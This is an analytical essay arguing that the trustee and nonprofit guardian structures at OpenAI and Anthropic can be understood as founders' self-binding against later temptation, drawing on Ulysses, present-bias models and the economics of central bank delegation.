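# Self-Binding as a Reason for Mission-Bound AI Companies

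## What the companies set up, and what it means to bind a later self

Self-binding, which economists and philosophers also call precommitment, means acting now to remove or penalise an option that one expects to be tempted by later. People do it when they leave the credit card at home or put the alarm clock across the bedroom. It is also one explanation for an unusual arrangement at two leading artificial intelligence companies, OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each has a body at the top whose job is to protect a mission. That body chooses most or all of the company's directors, so it can ultimately replace the people who run the company.

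This is puzzling because control of a valuable company is itself valuable, and founders usually go to some trouble to keep it, commonly by creating a second class of shares with extra votes. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reported that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, which typically leaves most of the votes with a small group of insiders. Founders who give other people the power to overrule them are doing the opposite. At the start of *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster concedes that on the face of it nobody has a motive to throw options away, since most people would rather have more money and more jobs to choose from. He replies that a person sometimes does better with fewer opportunities, and the standard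 example comes from Homer.

### Ulysses and the mast

In book 12 of Homer's *Odyssey*, in A. T. Murray's 1919 translation, the goddess Circe warns Ulysses (the Latin name for Odysseus) about the Sirens, who sit in a meadow among the bones of the men their singing has lured there. She tells him to stop his crew's ears with wax. If he wants to hear the song himself, the men must tie him hand and foot to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs them to let him go. Ulysses passes these orders on before the ship reaches the island. When he hears the song, he longs to go to it and signals to the crew with his eyebrows to free him. They keep rowing, and two of them, Perimedes and Eurylochus, add more rope. Once the ship is out of earshot, the men take out the wax and untie him.

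Any act of self-binding has four parts: a person who does the binding, a later self who is bound, a temptation, and someone who enforces the binding. Ulysses, while he is still far enough from the island to think calmly about it, has his crew tie him up so that he can't follow the Sirens' song when he hears it. In the corporate version, the founders do the binding when the company is young. Their later selves, years later, have a product that sells and competitors close behind. Trustees or nonprofit directors take the place of the crew.

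Ulysses needed the rope only because he wanted to hear the Sirens; otherwise he could have plugged his ears with wax, as his crew did. Founders who worried about what the AI business would do to their judgement could likewise have stayed out of it, and some of their critics wish they had. Anthropic argued in its 2023 account of its own governance that effective safety research depends on building frontier models (the most capable systems of their day), and that commercial success helps to pay for them. On that view, founders who want to do this research have to enter the business despite the risk to their judgement.

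The Sirens also tempt Ulysses with knowledge. They tell him that whoever listens goes home a wiser man, and the Dickinson College Commentaries note that they offer the kind of knowledge that bards supply elsewhere in the poem. Such a temptation looks like a good reason to the person who feels it. A founder who decides at the last minute that a risky launch is fine after all will also have reasons, and may well believe them.

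Krzysztof Pelc, a professor of international relations at Oxford, asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, a question he repeats in *Ulysses Unbound* (Pelc, 2026). Both are their captain, and both give clear orders. In the poem the crew can manage it because Ulysses has told them in advance what he will ask for and how to respond, and because the danger is in a fixed place that the ship visibly leaves behind. They also have wax in their ears, and without it they would want to steer for the meadow themselves. Trustees of an AI company have nobody to tell them where the danger lies, and nothing shields them from the temptations they are supposed to help the company resist.

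### The basic vocabulary

A plan suffers from *time inconsistency* when it is the best plan at the time it is made, but its maker no longer wants to carry it out when the moment comes, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. The last condition rules out ordinary changes of mind, such as calling off a picnic because of rain. Someone who swears off dessert in the morning and orders it at dinner has usually learned nothing new, since they knew all along that the menu would look good. In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, a pair of lectures on such cases, the economist Thomas Schelling (1982) contrasted two hotel guests who both know that they will want to watch the late film. The first makes sure that the room has a television. The second asks for a room without one, and might even pay extra for it. Both forecast the same wish, but only the first wants to satisfy it. One common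 cause of time inconsistency is *present bias*, the extra weight that people give to whatever is immediate, which economists have modelled in some detail.

The second guest's request is a *precommitment*. Many precommitments make giving in less attractive without making it impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a worker who means to save for retirement but, whenever she has a chance to save, prefers one more small indulgence first. She joins a scheme at work that will start diverting part of her pay in a month, charges a significant penalty for withdrawals and requires a month's notice before she can leave. She can still get at her money, but the penalty and the notice period make the indulgence unattractive. If no such scheme exists, she might promise a friend that she will save, which works to the extent that she hates breaking promises.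 Ulysses went further and took away his own power to act. Company founders have the same range of choices, from a public pledge that would be embarrassing to break to an irrevocable transfer of votes.

A *Ulysses contract* is an agreement in which someone instructs other people to hold them to an earlier decision even if they later object. For example, you might hand a friend your car keys at the start of a party and tell the friend not to return them, however well you argue. In a more serious example from psychiatry, a patient authorizes a doctor in advance to commit him to hospital during an episode in which he refuses treatment.

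The law does little to enforce such agreements. If your friend gives in and returns the keys, you have no claim against him. Schelling pointed out that an American could not check into a weight-loss farm and legally bind the managers to keep him there once he asked to leave. Courts enforce promises to other people, and the person who receives a promise can always waive it. A promise to oneself therefore has no legal force, because the person who made it can also waive it. Schelling's example of a way around this was to join the army. Enlistment holds because the army wants the soldier for its own purposes and will come after him if he deserts. Nobody else has a reason to enforce a private vow to do twenty push-ups before breakfast, and Schelling saw that as a basic difficulty with enforcing vows at all. A founder who vows to put safety before revenue faces the same difficulty. Someone else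 must want the vow kept and be able to enforce it.

For companies, that someone is a *guardian*, a person or body that has power over the company's decisions in order to protect its mission and does not answer to investors in the ordinary way. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, use the word for the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic, and are sceptical of them. The nearest everyday equivalent is a trustee who manages a young heir's money and can refuse to spend it on a sports car. Schelling imagined adults arranging this for themselves, by signing over control of their bank account and car keys to someone with the authority to refuse them.

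A *release* is any rule that lets someone undo or override the arrangement. The month's notice in the retirement scheme is a release, and so is the understanding that your friend returns the keys in the morning. Most sensible bindings include one because facts change. Schelling gives the example of a man who has arranged to forfeit money if he smokes and then learns that he is terminally ill. How well a binding works depends heavily on who holds the release and what triggers it. Ulysses went free when the ship had passed the Sirens. If he could have ended the arrangement by nodding, the rope would not have held him while they sang. At Anthropic, according to Fried and Reiter, a large majority of investors can get rid of the guardians. Fried and Reiter call this release a "kill switch".

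### Three legal forms and who can enforce them

Courts don't enforce a founder's private vow, so a company that wants to bind itself has to use a legal form that gives rights to others. OpenAI and Anthropic use three such forms.

Under **nonprofit control**, a nonprofit corporation governs a business. The nonprofit must serve its stated purpose and may not distribute profits to private individuals. McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024), in *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, note that the nonprofit's board typically chooses its own successors and that there are no shareholders to vote the directors out or sue them. State attorneys general, who supervise charities, are mainly responsible for enforcement. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recounts that critics wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware to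 try to stop OpenAI from removing its nonprofit's control. These officials can also agree to loosen the terms. Jesse Fried told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to them to modify an October 2025 agreement, should the company's structure get in the way of a stock market listing.

A **public benefit corporation** is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' returns with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. But only stockholders can elect, remove or sue the directors, and they are the people least likely to object when a company puts profit ahead of its public benefit. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that he knew of no way for the public to sue over neglect of the mission, and described the form as giving the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue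 that a company could use the public benefit as a pretext, and that the form would do little to stop it.

In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue them. A **purpose trust** serves a stated purpose and has no named beneficiaries, so nobody automatically has that right. Usually the trust document names an enforcer or a court appoints one. When Anthropic announced its purpose trust in 2023, it named five trustees but no enforcer.

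### The two companies

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders believed that this form would let them develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, while "unencumbered by profit incentives", in a phrase the Future of Life Institute quotes. Donations did not cover the cost of the research, so the nonprofit set up a for-profit arm to raise money from investors. Since a restructuring in October 2025, that arm has been a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and holds a stake in it that was worth about $130 billion at the time of the restructuring. The founders explicitly named profit as a temptation. They also foresaw the fear of falling behind rivals, since OpenAI's charter commits the company to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and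 help it instead if a race develops late in the work on AGI.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, and its guardian is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a purpose trust whose single Class T share elects a majority of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who advised the company as outside counsel, describe the trustees in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) as experts whose power would grow over time. The founders have kept some power themselves. Lichtenberg reports that, under the structure adopted for the company's 2026 stock market listing, a company owned by the seven founders holds another single share, Class F, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Anthropic faces the same two temptations as OpenAI, and they are hard to separate. Israel told TIME that having the best model on the market early brings a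 clear economic advantage, while each extra week of testing makes a safe launch more certain. He said it was very important "that we not be railroaded" into launching a model whose safety was in doubt.

Israel's remark is about as close as anyone at either company comes to asking to be bound. Anthropic's official explanation leans more on externalities, the company's effects on people who never dealt with it. Externalities are a good reason to have someone on the board speak for the public, but they don't explain why founders who already believe in the mission couldn't do that themselves. One answer is that the founders expect to see things differently when a launch is a week away and a rival has just announced its own. But they may have been thinking of their successors or investors, or have wanted to reassure the public and the researchers they hoped to hire, and founders with any of those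 motives might have signed much the same documents. The documents are still the best place to look, because someone who expects to be tempted needs provisions that someone who only wants to look trustworthy does not. The questions are what a real wish to be bound would require, and whether the structures at OpenAI and Anthropic, as of December 2026, include it.

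## Why a sincere promise can fail when the moment comes

The kind of protection that founders need when they expect to be tempted depends on why their promise would fail. Suppose an AI company sincerely promises to run a full round of safety tests before every launch, then skips them. The founders may have shown present bias, giving extra weight to this quarter's gains once the quarter arrived. Their incentives may have changed even though their values and patience had not, because other people had already acted on the promise and keeping it would gain the company nothing more. Or the founders may have learned something, for instance that the tests miss the danger they are supposed to catch.

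Present bias and changed incentives both make plans time-inconsistent, but they call for different remedies. Founders who fear their own present bias could keep a binding commitment secret and it would still work. If they fear that their incentives will change, outsiders have to see the commitment and believe in it. Changing a plan after learning something new is not time inconsistency, so founders who expect to learn need a way to be released rather than a stricter commitment.

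### Present bias

The economist Robert Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined someone who plans their spending over a period of years and correctly predicts their future wishes and means. He concluded that this person, if free to reconsider, generally won't stick to the plan, even though no new facts have come up.

His explanation uses the example of a glass of champagne on 26 September. A person might value it highly because that day is his birthday, which is as good a reason in January as in August. He might also value it more as the day approaches, simply because it is closer. Only the second reason can cause a sincere promise to fail, because the distance to each date shrinks as time passes and he ends up weighing the same two dates differently.

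People who discount the future at a constant rate keep to their plans. They give 1957 and 1958 the same relative importance in 1957 as they did in 1956, so the plan made in 1956 still looks right a year later. Strotz called this the harmony case and proved that, in his model, no other pattern of discounting by distance in time has this property. Impatience alone therefore doesn't make people abandon their plans. A very impatient person with a constant discount rate plans to spend the money early and then does so.

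Strotz suspected that most people are born overvaluing whatever is close in time, and that parents and social pressure train them out of it to varying degrees. He thought that people who see the problem in themselves have two options. They can precommit, as Strotz did when he took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though this meant giving up interest. Or they can reject any plan they know they won't follow and choose the best of the rest.

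Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) reduced this pattern to two numbers. David Laibson, an economist at Harvard, took the formula from a 1968 model of how much each generation cares about later ones, and applied it to the successive selves of one person. If u₀ is how good things are now, u₁ how good they are next period, and so on, the person maximises

U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + ...)

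Here δ represents ordinary patience, which applies equally to every step into the future. The parameter β represents present bias. It is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts everything that isn't happening now. A person with β = 1 has no present bias, as in Strotz's harmony case.

Take a company that could skip a safety test. Skipping it gains 10 in the quarter of the launch and costs 15 in the quarter after, when the faults that the test would have caught turn up in use. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 1, so that the founders have no ordinary impatience at all. One quarter before the launch, the gain and the cost both lie in the future and β marks down both of them:

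0.6 × (10 − 15) = −3

The founders plan to run the test. When the launch quarter arrives, the gain is immediate and β marks down only the cost:

10 − 0.6 × 15 = +1

They skip the test, although they knew both figures all along. (The figures measure how much each outcome matters to the founders when it happens. They are not sums of money, which a company can receive in one quarter and enjoy in another.)

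If the cost were 17, the founders would run the test even on the day, and if it were 8, skipping would have been the right plan from the beginning. Present bias leads them to skip wrongly when the cost is in between, where skipping is a mistake but not an obvious disaster. The result also depends on β. Laibson used 0.6 in his 1997 illustration but later took 0.7 as a typical value, and at 0.7 the skip is worth −0.5 on the day, so the test goes ahead.

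By the same arithmetic, the founders would give up as much as 3 a quarter ahead to make skipping impossible, but on the day they would give up no more than 1 to get the option back. A penalty slightly above 1 would therefore stop them from skipping if they felt it at once. If the penalty came a quarter later, they would discount it as they do other delayed effects, so it would have to exceed about 1.67.

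Delay is another remedy, and it needs no penalty. Laibson studied savers who own an asset that they must start selling one period before they receive the money. A saver who is tempted to spend now can't get the money in time to do so. A company could copy this by requiring its founders to decide a full quarter before launch whether to skip any test. They would then be deciding at a time when they value skipping the test at −3.

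Laibson also pointed out that penalties have a legal weakness. American courts enforce damages that compensate someone for a loss, but generally refuse to enforce a sum meant only to frighten the promisor into performing. Founders might agree to pay an outsider a fortune if they ever skip a test, but if the outsider loses nothing when they skip it, the outsider probably can't collect. A binding that relies on money works better if the founders have already handed the money over.

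Strotz said the decision-maker in his theory could be a firm as well as a person. He admitted that he had no good answer to what we should think of an irrevocable trust whose maker later tries to revoke it, because he saw no neutral way to choose between the earlier self and the later one. In practice, though, he trusted people to make decisions for themselves as long as those decisions took effect a couple of years later. By that standard, founders should set the limits that will bind them well before they have anything to launch.

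### When the incentives change and the person does not

A company whose founders have no present bias can still break its promise. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) described a government that knows exactly how its policies work, takes the whole future into account and never changes its mind about what it wants. If it does the best thing at every moment, it ends up with a worse result than if it had followed a rule. This happens because other people make decisions based on what they expect the government to do later. Kydland and Prescott stressed that the worse result was "not due to myopia".

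In one of their examples, the best outcome is that nobody builds on a flood plain. But if people do build there, the government's best choice is to protect them with dams and levees. People know this, so they build, and the army engineers then put up the dams and levees. If the government could make a believable promise never to do so, no one would move in and the protection would not be needed.

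Patents work in a similar way. Inventors put in years of effort because they expect a patent. Once the invention exists, the public would be better off if the government refused the patent and let everybody use the idea. Few people would recommend this, because they can see that it would discourage future inventors. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), the background paper to their Nobel prize, contrasts their theory with Strotz's. Strotz attributes the inconsistency to preferences that change over time, while Kydland and Prescott attribute it to the constraints, since what the government can achieve depends on what people already expect.

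Their best-known example is inflation, which Barro and Gordon (1983), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model*, worked out in detail. Their model uses unemployment, but it is easier to follow with output. Let π be inflation, πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages, and y the amount by which output exceeds its normal level. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper than workers had bargained for, so firms hire more people and output rises:

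y = π − πᵉ

The policymaker dislikes inflation and would like output to be higher than normal by an amount k, because taxes and unemployment benefits keep the normal level too low. The loss to be minimised is

L = ½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

where λ is the importance of output relative to inflation. The public shares these preferences, so there is no conflict of interest anywhere in the model.

Suppose first that the policymaker chooses inflation after people have fixed their wages. This is called discretion. The policymaker takes πᵉ as given, and the loss is smallest where its derivative with respect to π is zero:

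π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

People can solve this problem as well as the policymaker can, so they expect the inflation they get. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives π = λk. Output stays at its normal level because nobody is surprised, so the country has inflation with no gain in output.

Now suppose that the policymaker can commit to an inflation rate in advance. People will expect that rate, whatever it is, so y is zero and the choice affects only inflation. The best choice is π = 0.

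With λ = 1 and k = 2, the loss is 4 under discretion and 2 under commitment. Two more cases show why a mere announcement of zero inflation would not hold.

| What people expect | What the policymaker does | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation of 0 | Keeps it at 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Inflation of 0 | Raises it to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Inflation of 2 | Sets it at 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Inflation of 2 | Keeps it at 0 | −2 | 8 |

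If people believe the announcement, the policymaker can cut the loss from 2 to 1 by breaking it. But people can see that coming. If they expect inflation of 1, the policymaker's best response is 1.5, and if they expect 1.5, it is 1.75. The policymaker stops wanting to go higher only at 2, where more inflation would hurt as much as the extra output would help. Giving in to the temptation gains nothing because everyone has foreseen it. But holding out would be worse, because zero inflation causes a recession and a loss of 8 when people have built 2 into their wages.

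A policymaker who cares more about output gets a worse result. With λ = 3, inflation under discretion rises to 6 while output stays normal. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits this reasoning with explaining why inflation stayed high in many countries in the 1970s, even though their governments kept promising to lower it.

Kydland and Prescott suggested a legal delay between a policy decision and its implementation, much like the delay that stops Laibson's savers. Their delay works because people learn about the policy before they have to act on it. The Academy notes that fixed rules have to be simple, so they work badly when unforeseen events occur. Economists later looked for ways to keep some flexibility, such as handing the decision to someone else.

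### From inflation to an AI company

An AI company that promises caution wants other people to act on that promise. Researchers who worry about the technology turn down better-paid jobs to work there, donors give money, and lawmakers who trust the company decide they can wait to pass stricter rules. Once they have done so, the company has what it wanted from the promise, and another month of testing brings it little besides delay. The founders may be as patient and public-spirited as ever, but they now have less reason to keep their promise, like a government that promised a patent to encourage an invention and already has the invention.

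If outsiders expect the promise to fail, they don't act on it. Researchers ask for more money, donors don't give, and lawmakers impose rules. A company that is cautious anyway is in the last row of the table, where it has all the disadvantages of restraint without the trust that was supposed to offset them. Founders with no weakness of will would therefore have a selfish reason to want a binding that outsiders can check.

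The most important of several flaws in the comparison is that outsiders can see inflation, because statisticians publish it, but often can't see whether a company cut its testing short. In Barro and Gordon's model nobody stays fooled, so giving in gains nothing. A company might fool people for years, and it would benefit from breaking its promise for as long as it did. This weakens the founders' selfish reason to bind themselves and gives everyone else more reason to insist that they do.

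The model also leaves out conflicts of interest. Its policymaker wants what the public wants, and even the surprise inflation does some good. When an AI company quietly drops a precaution, much of the risk falls on people who get nothing in return. A company might break its promise for that reason alone, without any time inconsistency. A promise that was never in the company's interest to keep needs an enforcer whether or not the founders expect to be tempted.

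Reputation also gives a company a reason to keep its promises, since breaking one may lead researchers to resign, donors to stop giving, and lawmakers to withdraw their support. *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) describes a public that punishes a policymaker who cheats by expecting high inflation for the next period only. The loss from this punishment is as large as the gain from cheating, but it comes a period later and so counts for slightly less. Reputation therefore can't quite sustain zero inflation in the paper's example. It can sustain a rate between zero and the rate under discretion, and this rate is closer to the discretionary one the less the policymaker cares about the future.

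An AI company with many launches ahead of it has a strong reason to keep its promises, because breaking one would damage its reputation. That reason is weaker if its founders believe the next launch will settle who leads the industry, since they then have less reason to care what people will think afterwards. Present bias can weaken it further. With β = 0.6, founders weigh only 60% of any future loss of trust against an immediate gain.

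### Do people choose to be bound?

If people know they are prone to temptation, some of them should be willing to accept restrictions whose only benefit is to guard against it. Two field experiments in the Philippines tested this by offering such restrictions to ordinary people.

For *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a bank to design an account that restricted customers' access to their own savings. They surveyed 1,777 current and former clients and, a month later, offered the account to 710 of them, chosen at random, of whom 202 (28.4%) opened one. The survey had included hypothetical choices between smaller sums sooner and larger sums later. According to the American Economic Association's registry of randomized trials, women who were more patient about distant choices than about immediate ones were significantly more likely to open the account. That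 is the pattern present bias would produce. After twelve months, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among clients assigned to the offer, including the large majority who turned it down, than in the control group.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, offered smokers an account that they would pay into for six months before taking a urine test for nicotine and cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. They got their money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. The bank already held the money, so nobody had to go to court to collect a penalty. Only 11% of the smokers offered the account signed up, but the whole group offered it was still 3 percentage points more likely than the control group to pass the test at six months, and the difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months. If the offer helped only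 those who signed up, their chance of passing must have risen by roughly 27 points.

J-PAL's *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomized trials, reports that 66% of the smokers who signed up to deposit money did not quit. It adds that deposit collectors visited some clients frequently, and that nobody knows how much of the effect came from the visits and how much from the money. Another group of smokers in the trial was offered free cards with cues for resisting cravings. More than 99% accepted the cards, but the cards had no effect on smoking. A company that publishes a statement of its values without giving up any power is more like the smokers who took the cards than those who put down a deposit.

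Both experiments show that some people want to be bound and that binding can change what they do. But these people were savers and smokers facing familiar temptations, and most of those who received the offers declined. Laibson (2015) examines this reluctance in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?* He counts something as a commitment only if it restricts a person's choices and brings no other benefit, such as a tax break. He finds that, by this definition, usually only a minority of experimental subjects commit themselves, they will rarely pay much to do so, and behavioural economists or their students helped to create nearly all the commitment products that exist.

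Strotz wondered why precommitment wasn't more common, and thought the reason was uncertainty, since people also pay to keep their options open. Laibson illustrated the idea with a hypothetical household that has to do an hour's paperwork and loses $5 for each day it waits. The effort costs the equivalent of $20 on average, but ranges from nothing to $40 depending on how busy the day is. With β = 0.7, the household will put the job off for longer than it should. It still prefers not to commit, because a deadline might force it to do the paperwork on a terrible day. If setting up the commitment also costs $5 in fees and bother, commitment is worthwhile in far fewer cases. Laibson concluded that the demand for commitment is "a special case rather than the general case".

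An AI company's future is much less predictable than a household's paperwork, so on this reasoning founders should be reluctant to bind themselves. Those who do may be unusually worried about temptation, or may fear an unusually large harm. They may also benefit in other ways, such as easier hiring or lawmakers' trust, in which case Laibson wouldn't count the binding as a pure commitment.

Many people also fail to see the temptation coming. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin distinguish *sophisticated* people, who know they will be tempted, from *naive* people, who expect to behave well when the time comes. A fully naive person sees no reason to accept any restriction. In Laibson's calculations, partly naive people, who know they have a problem but underestimate it, are also less interested in commitment than they should be. Founders who are sure that success won't change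 them are naive in this sense, and they are unlikely to ask for guardians to restrain them.

O'Donoghue and Rabin found that self-knowledge helps with unpleasant tasks, which naive people keep putting off, but can make people give in sooner when the reward is immediate. A product launch is an immediate reward. Suppose a company can launch once, in any of three quarters, and the launch is worth 10 in the first, 15 in the second and 24 in the third, because more testing makes a better product. Let β = 0.6 and δ = 1 again. In the second quarter, the founders will compare 15 now with 0.6 × 24 = 14.4 later, and launch.

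Naive founders don't foresee this. In the first quarter they value launching immediately at 10 and waiting until the third quarter at 14.4, so they wait, but in the second quarter they give in and launch for 15. Sophisticated founders know that if they waited, they would launch in the second quarter. Waiting is therefore worth only 0.6 × 15 = 9 to them, so they launch at once and get 10, which is less than the naive founders get. If they could bind themselves in the first quarter to launch in the third, they would, since 14.4 is more than 10. Founders who know their own weakness but have no means of binding themselves may therefore be the quickest to give in.

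*Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) describes how naive people can still end up with useful restrictions. They choose organisations whose members have done well in the past and accept the rules without knowing why they help. A worker might pick an employer whose retired staff seem comfortable, and learn later that the pension scheme is strict. Founders of AI companies can't do this yet, because companies like OpenAI and Anthropic are too new for anyone to know which of their rules work. They have to foresee the temptation themselves, or deal with people who foresee it for them and won't accept a promise alone.

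## Handing the decision to an independent guardian

People who doubt they will keep a promise can give the decision to someone who feels the temptation less. Governments do this when they let an independent central bank set interest rates. Economists have argued for forty years about when this works and can test their theories against decades of inflation figures, so central banks are a good place to start in judging what a guardian could do for an AI company.

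### A guardian who cares less about the tempting goal

A guardian whose priorities differ from yours can serve you better than one who wants exactly what you want. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society may do better with a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the society itself does.

The inflation model from the previous section shows why. Its policymaker, here called the owner of the decision, wanted output to be k = 2 above normal and gave output a weight of λ = 1. Without commitment, inflation came out at λk = 2 and the loss was 4. Now suppose that the owner hands the decision to a guardian whose weight on output is only 0.25. People know this when they agree their wages, so they expect inflation of 0.25 × 2 = 0.5, and they get it. Output is normal, as before. By the owner's own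 weights, the loss is

½ × 0.5² + ½ × (0 − 2)² = 2.125

This is close to 2, the loss under a perfect commitment to zero inflation. The guardian can get this close without special willpower, as long as its wish for extra output is weaker and everyone knows that it is.

A guardian who cared only about inflation would seem to be better still, since inflation would then be zero. But such a guardian would respond badly to surprises. Suppose that an event such as a jump in oil prices changes output by ε after people have fixed their wages:

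y = π − πᵉ + ε

The shock ε is zero on average, and whoever sets inflation sees it first. Minimising the loss as before gives

π = λk − ελ/(1 + λ)

The owner would offset 0.5ε of the shock, and the guardian offsets only 0.2ε. If a shock lowers output by 2, the owner would let inflation rise by 1, which leaves output 1 below normal. The guardian lets inflation rise by 0.4, which leaves output 1.6 below normal. The table compares the owner's average losses when shocks have a standard deviation of 2.

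| Who decides | Average inflation | Offset to a shock | Owner's loss without shocks | Owner's average loss with shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner (weight 1) | 2 | 0.5ε | 4 | 5 |
| Guardian with weight 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.2ε | 2.125 | 3.485 |
| Guardian with weight 0 | 0 | None | 2 | 4 |

With shocks of this size, the moderate guardian is the best of the three. If the shocks' standard deviation were above about 4.6, the owner would do better to keep the decision than to give it to this guardian, although a guardian with a weight only slightly below 1 would still help. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal central banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

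An owner will still complain about a good guardian. Rogoff pointed out in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*, presented in 1986, that Congress may sincerely want lower interest rates once people have fixed their wages. It reappoints the strict central banker anyway, because people then expect less inflation in the next period. Founders who complain about their trustees before a launch may likewise be glad to have them the rest of the time.

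A guardian of this kind also helps against present bias. In the previous section, founders with β = 0.6 skipped a safety test because a gain of 10 now outweighed a later cost of 15, which felt like 9. Suppose they give the decision to a guardian who is just as short-sighted but cares half as much about the launch. The guardian compares 5 with 9 and runs the test. But if skipping the test would cost only 9, the founders would be right to skip it for a gain of 10, while the guardian would compare 5 with 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 and still insist on the test. A guardian who gave the launch a weight of 0.6 would get both cases right, but to pick that person, the founders would have to know exactly how short-sighted they were going to be.

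Later economists found ways to reduce inflation without worsening the response to shocks. Carl Walsh proposed giving the central banker the owner's preferences plus a penalty for inflation. In this example, a penalty of 2 for each point of inflation brings average inflation to zero and leaves the response to shocks at 0.5ε. Lars Svensson's *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* gets the same result by giving the central banker an inflation target below the rate that society wants. Here the target would be −2, and a banker tempted to overshoot it by 2 would deliver zero inflation. Both solutions require a result that outsiders can measure.

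### Does delegation only move the problem?

Bennett McCallum, an economist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought this literature had overlooked whoever appoints the guardian. In *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence*, McCallum (1995) argued that a contract between a government and its central bank only relocates the motive for inconsistency. A government that can't resist inflation will also find it hard to resist interfering with the central bank.

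His claim holds in the model if the owner can overrule the guardian without penalty. Once people have built inflation of 0.5 into their wages, the owner would like to set inflation at 1.25 instead, which would cut the loss from 2.125 to about 1.56. People foresee this and expect more inflation, so inflation returns to 2. Likewise, trustees do not bind founders who can dismiss them the week before a launch.

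Dismissing a guardian usually costs something, though, in time, money or embarrassment. Jensen (1997), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation*, studied how much this helps. In his model, which Rotondi (2000), in *Credibility of Optimal Monetary Delegation: Do We Really Need Prohibitive Reappointment Costs?*, restates, the government announces a penalty that the central banker will pay for inflation. People then fix their wages, after which the government can change the penalty, at a cost that rises with the square of the change. If c is the weight of that cost, the numbers used here give

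inflation = 2 / (1 + 4c)

Inflation is 2 if a reversal is free, 1 if its cost c is 0.25, and 0.4 if c is 1. It reaches zero only if c is infinite. When c is 1, the government announces a penalty of 2.4 and later cuts it to 1.6, as everyone expected. A costly reversal therefore makes delegation useful but not completely reliable.

Jensen also found that these costs can make concern for reputation a weaker reason to keep a promise. Suppose people trust a government until it cheats, and then expect the worst for one period. Without a guardian, a government that cheats on a promise of zero inflation gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next period, so it keeps the promise if it values the next period at least half as much as this one. With a guardian and c = 1, the gain from cheating falls to about 0.33. The later loss falls further, to 0.4, because the guardian keeps inflation fairly low even when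 nobody trusts the government. The government then keeps its promise only if it values the next period at least 83% as much as this one. By the same logic, a company whose trustees would prevent the worst outcomes has less to fear from losing the public's trust.

Defenders of delegation replied that dismissing a guardian is harder in practice than McCallum's argument implies. Alberto Alesina, whom Rotondi quotes, pointed out that a government can go back on an announcement more easily than it can remove a central banker. The difference is largest when removal requires agreement among several people who want different things. Keefer and Stasavage (2003), in *The limits of delegation*, found that delegation is more likely to make policy credible when several political actors hold vetoes. But Rogoff had noticed that if a legislature unanimously wanted to overrule the central bank, nobody in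 it would use the available procedures to stall. Similarly, a rule that requires both founders and investors to approve the removal of trustees gives little protection when both groups want to launch.

Even a guardian whom the owner can eventually remove is useful if removal is slow. Torsten Persson and Guido Tabellini argued that the institution needs to be hard to change only while existing wage contracts last, because surprise inflation has no effect once people have had time to adjust. Similarly, a company's guardian needs to be hard to remove only while the temptation lasts. If founders needed six months to replace their trustees, they could not do it in time to win a race that would end in three months.

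Guardians also have reputations. Rotondi objected that Jensen had considered only the government's reputation, whereas a far-sighted central banker might build a record of low inflation that the government would not want to throw away. In that case, dismissing the banker has to be fairly difficult, but not prohibitively so. Driffill and Rotondi concluded in *Delegation of Monetary Policy* that delegation lets more kinds of economies sustain zero inflation. This depends on outsiders knowing the real terms of the arrangement. Maurice Obstfeld and Rogoff warned that a government could secretly compensate a central banker for the penalties inflation brings. A company could similarly give supposedly independent trustees paid work or a stake in its success.

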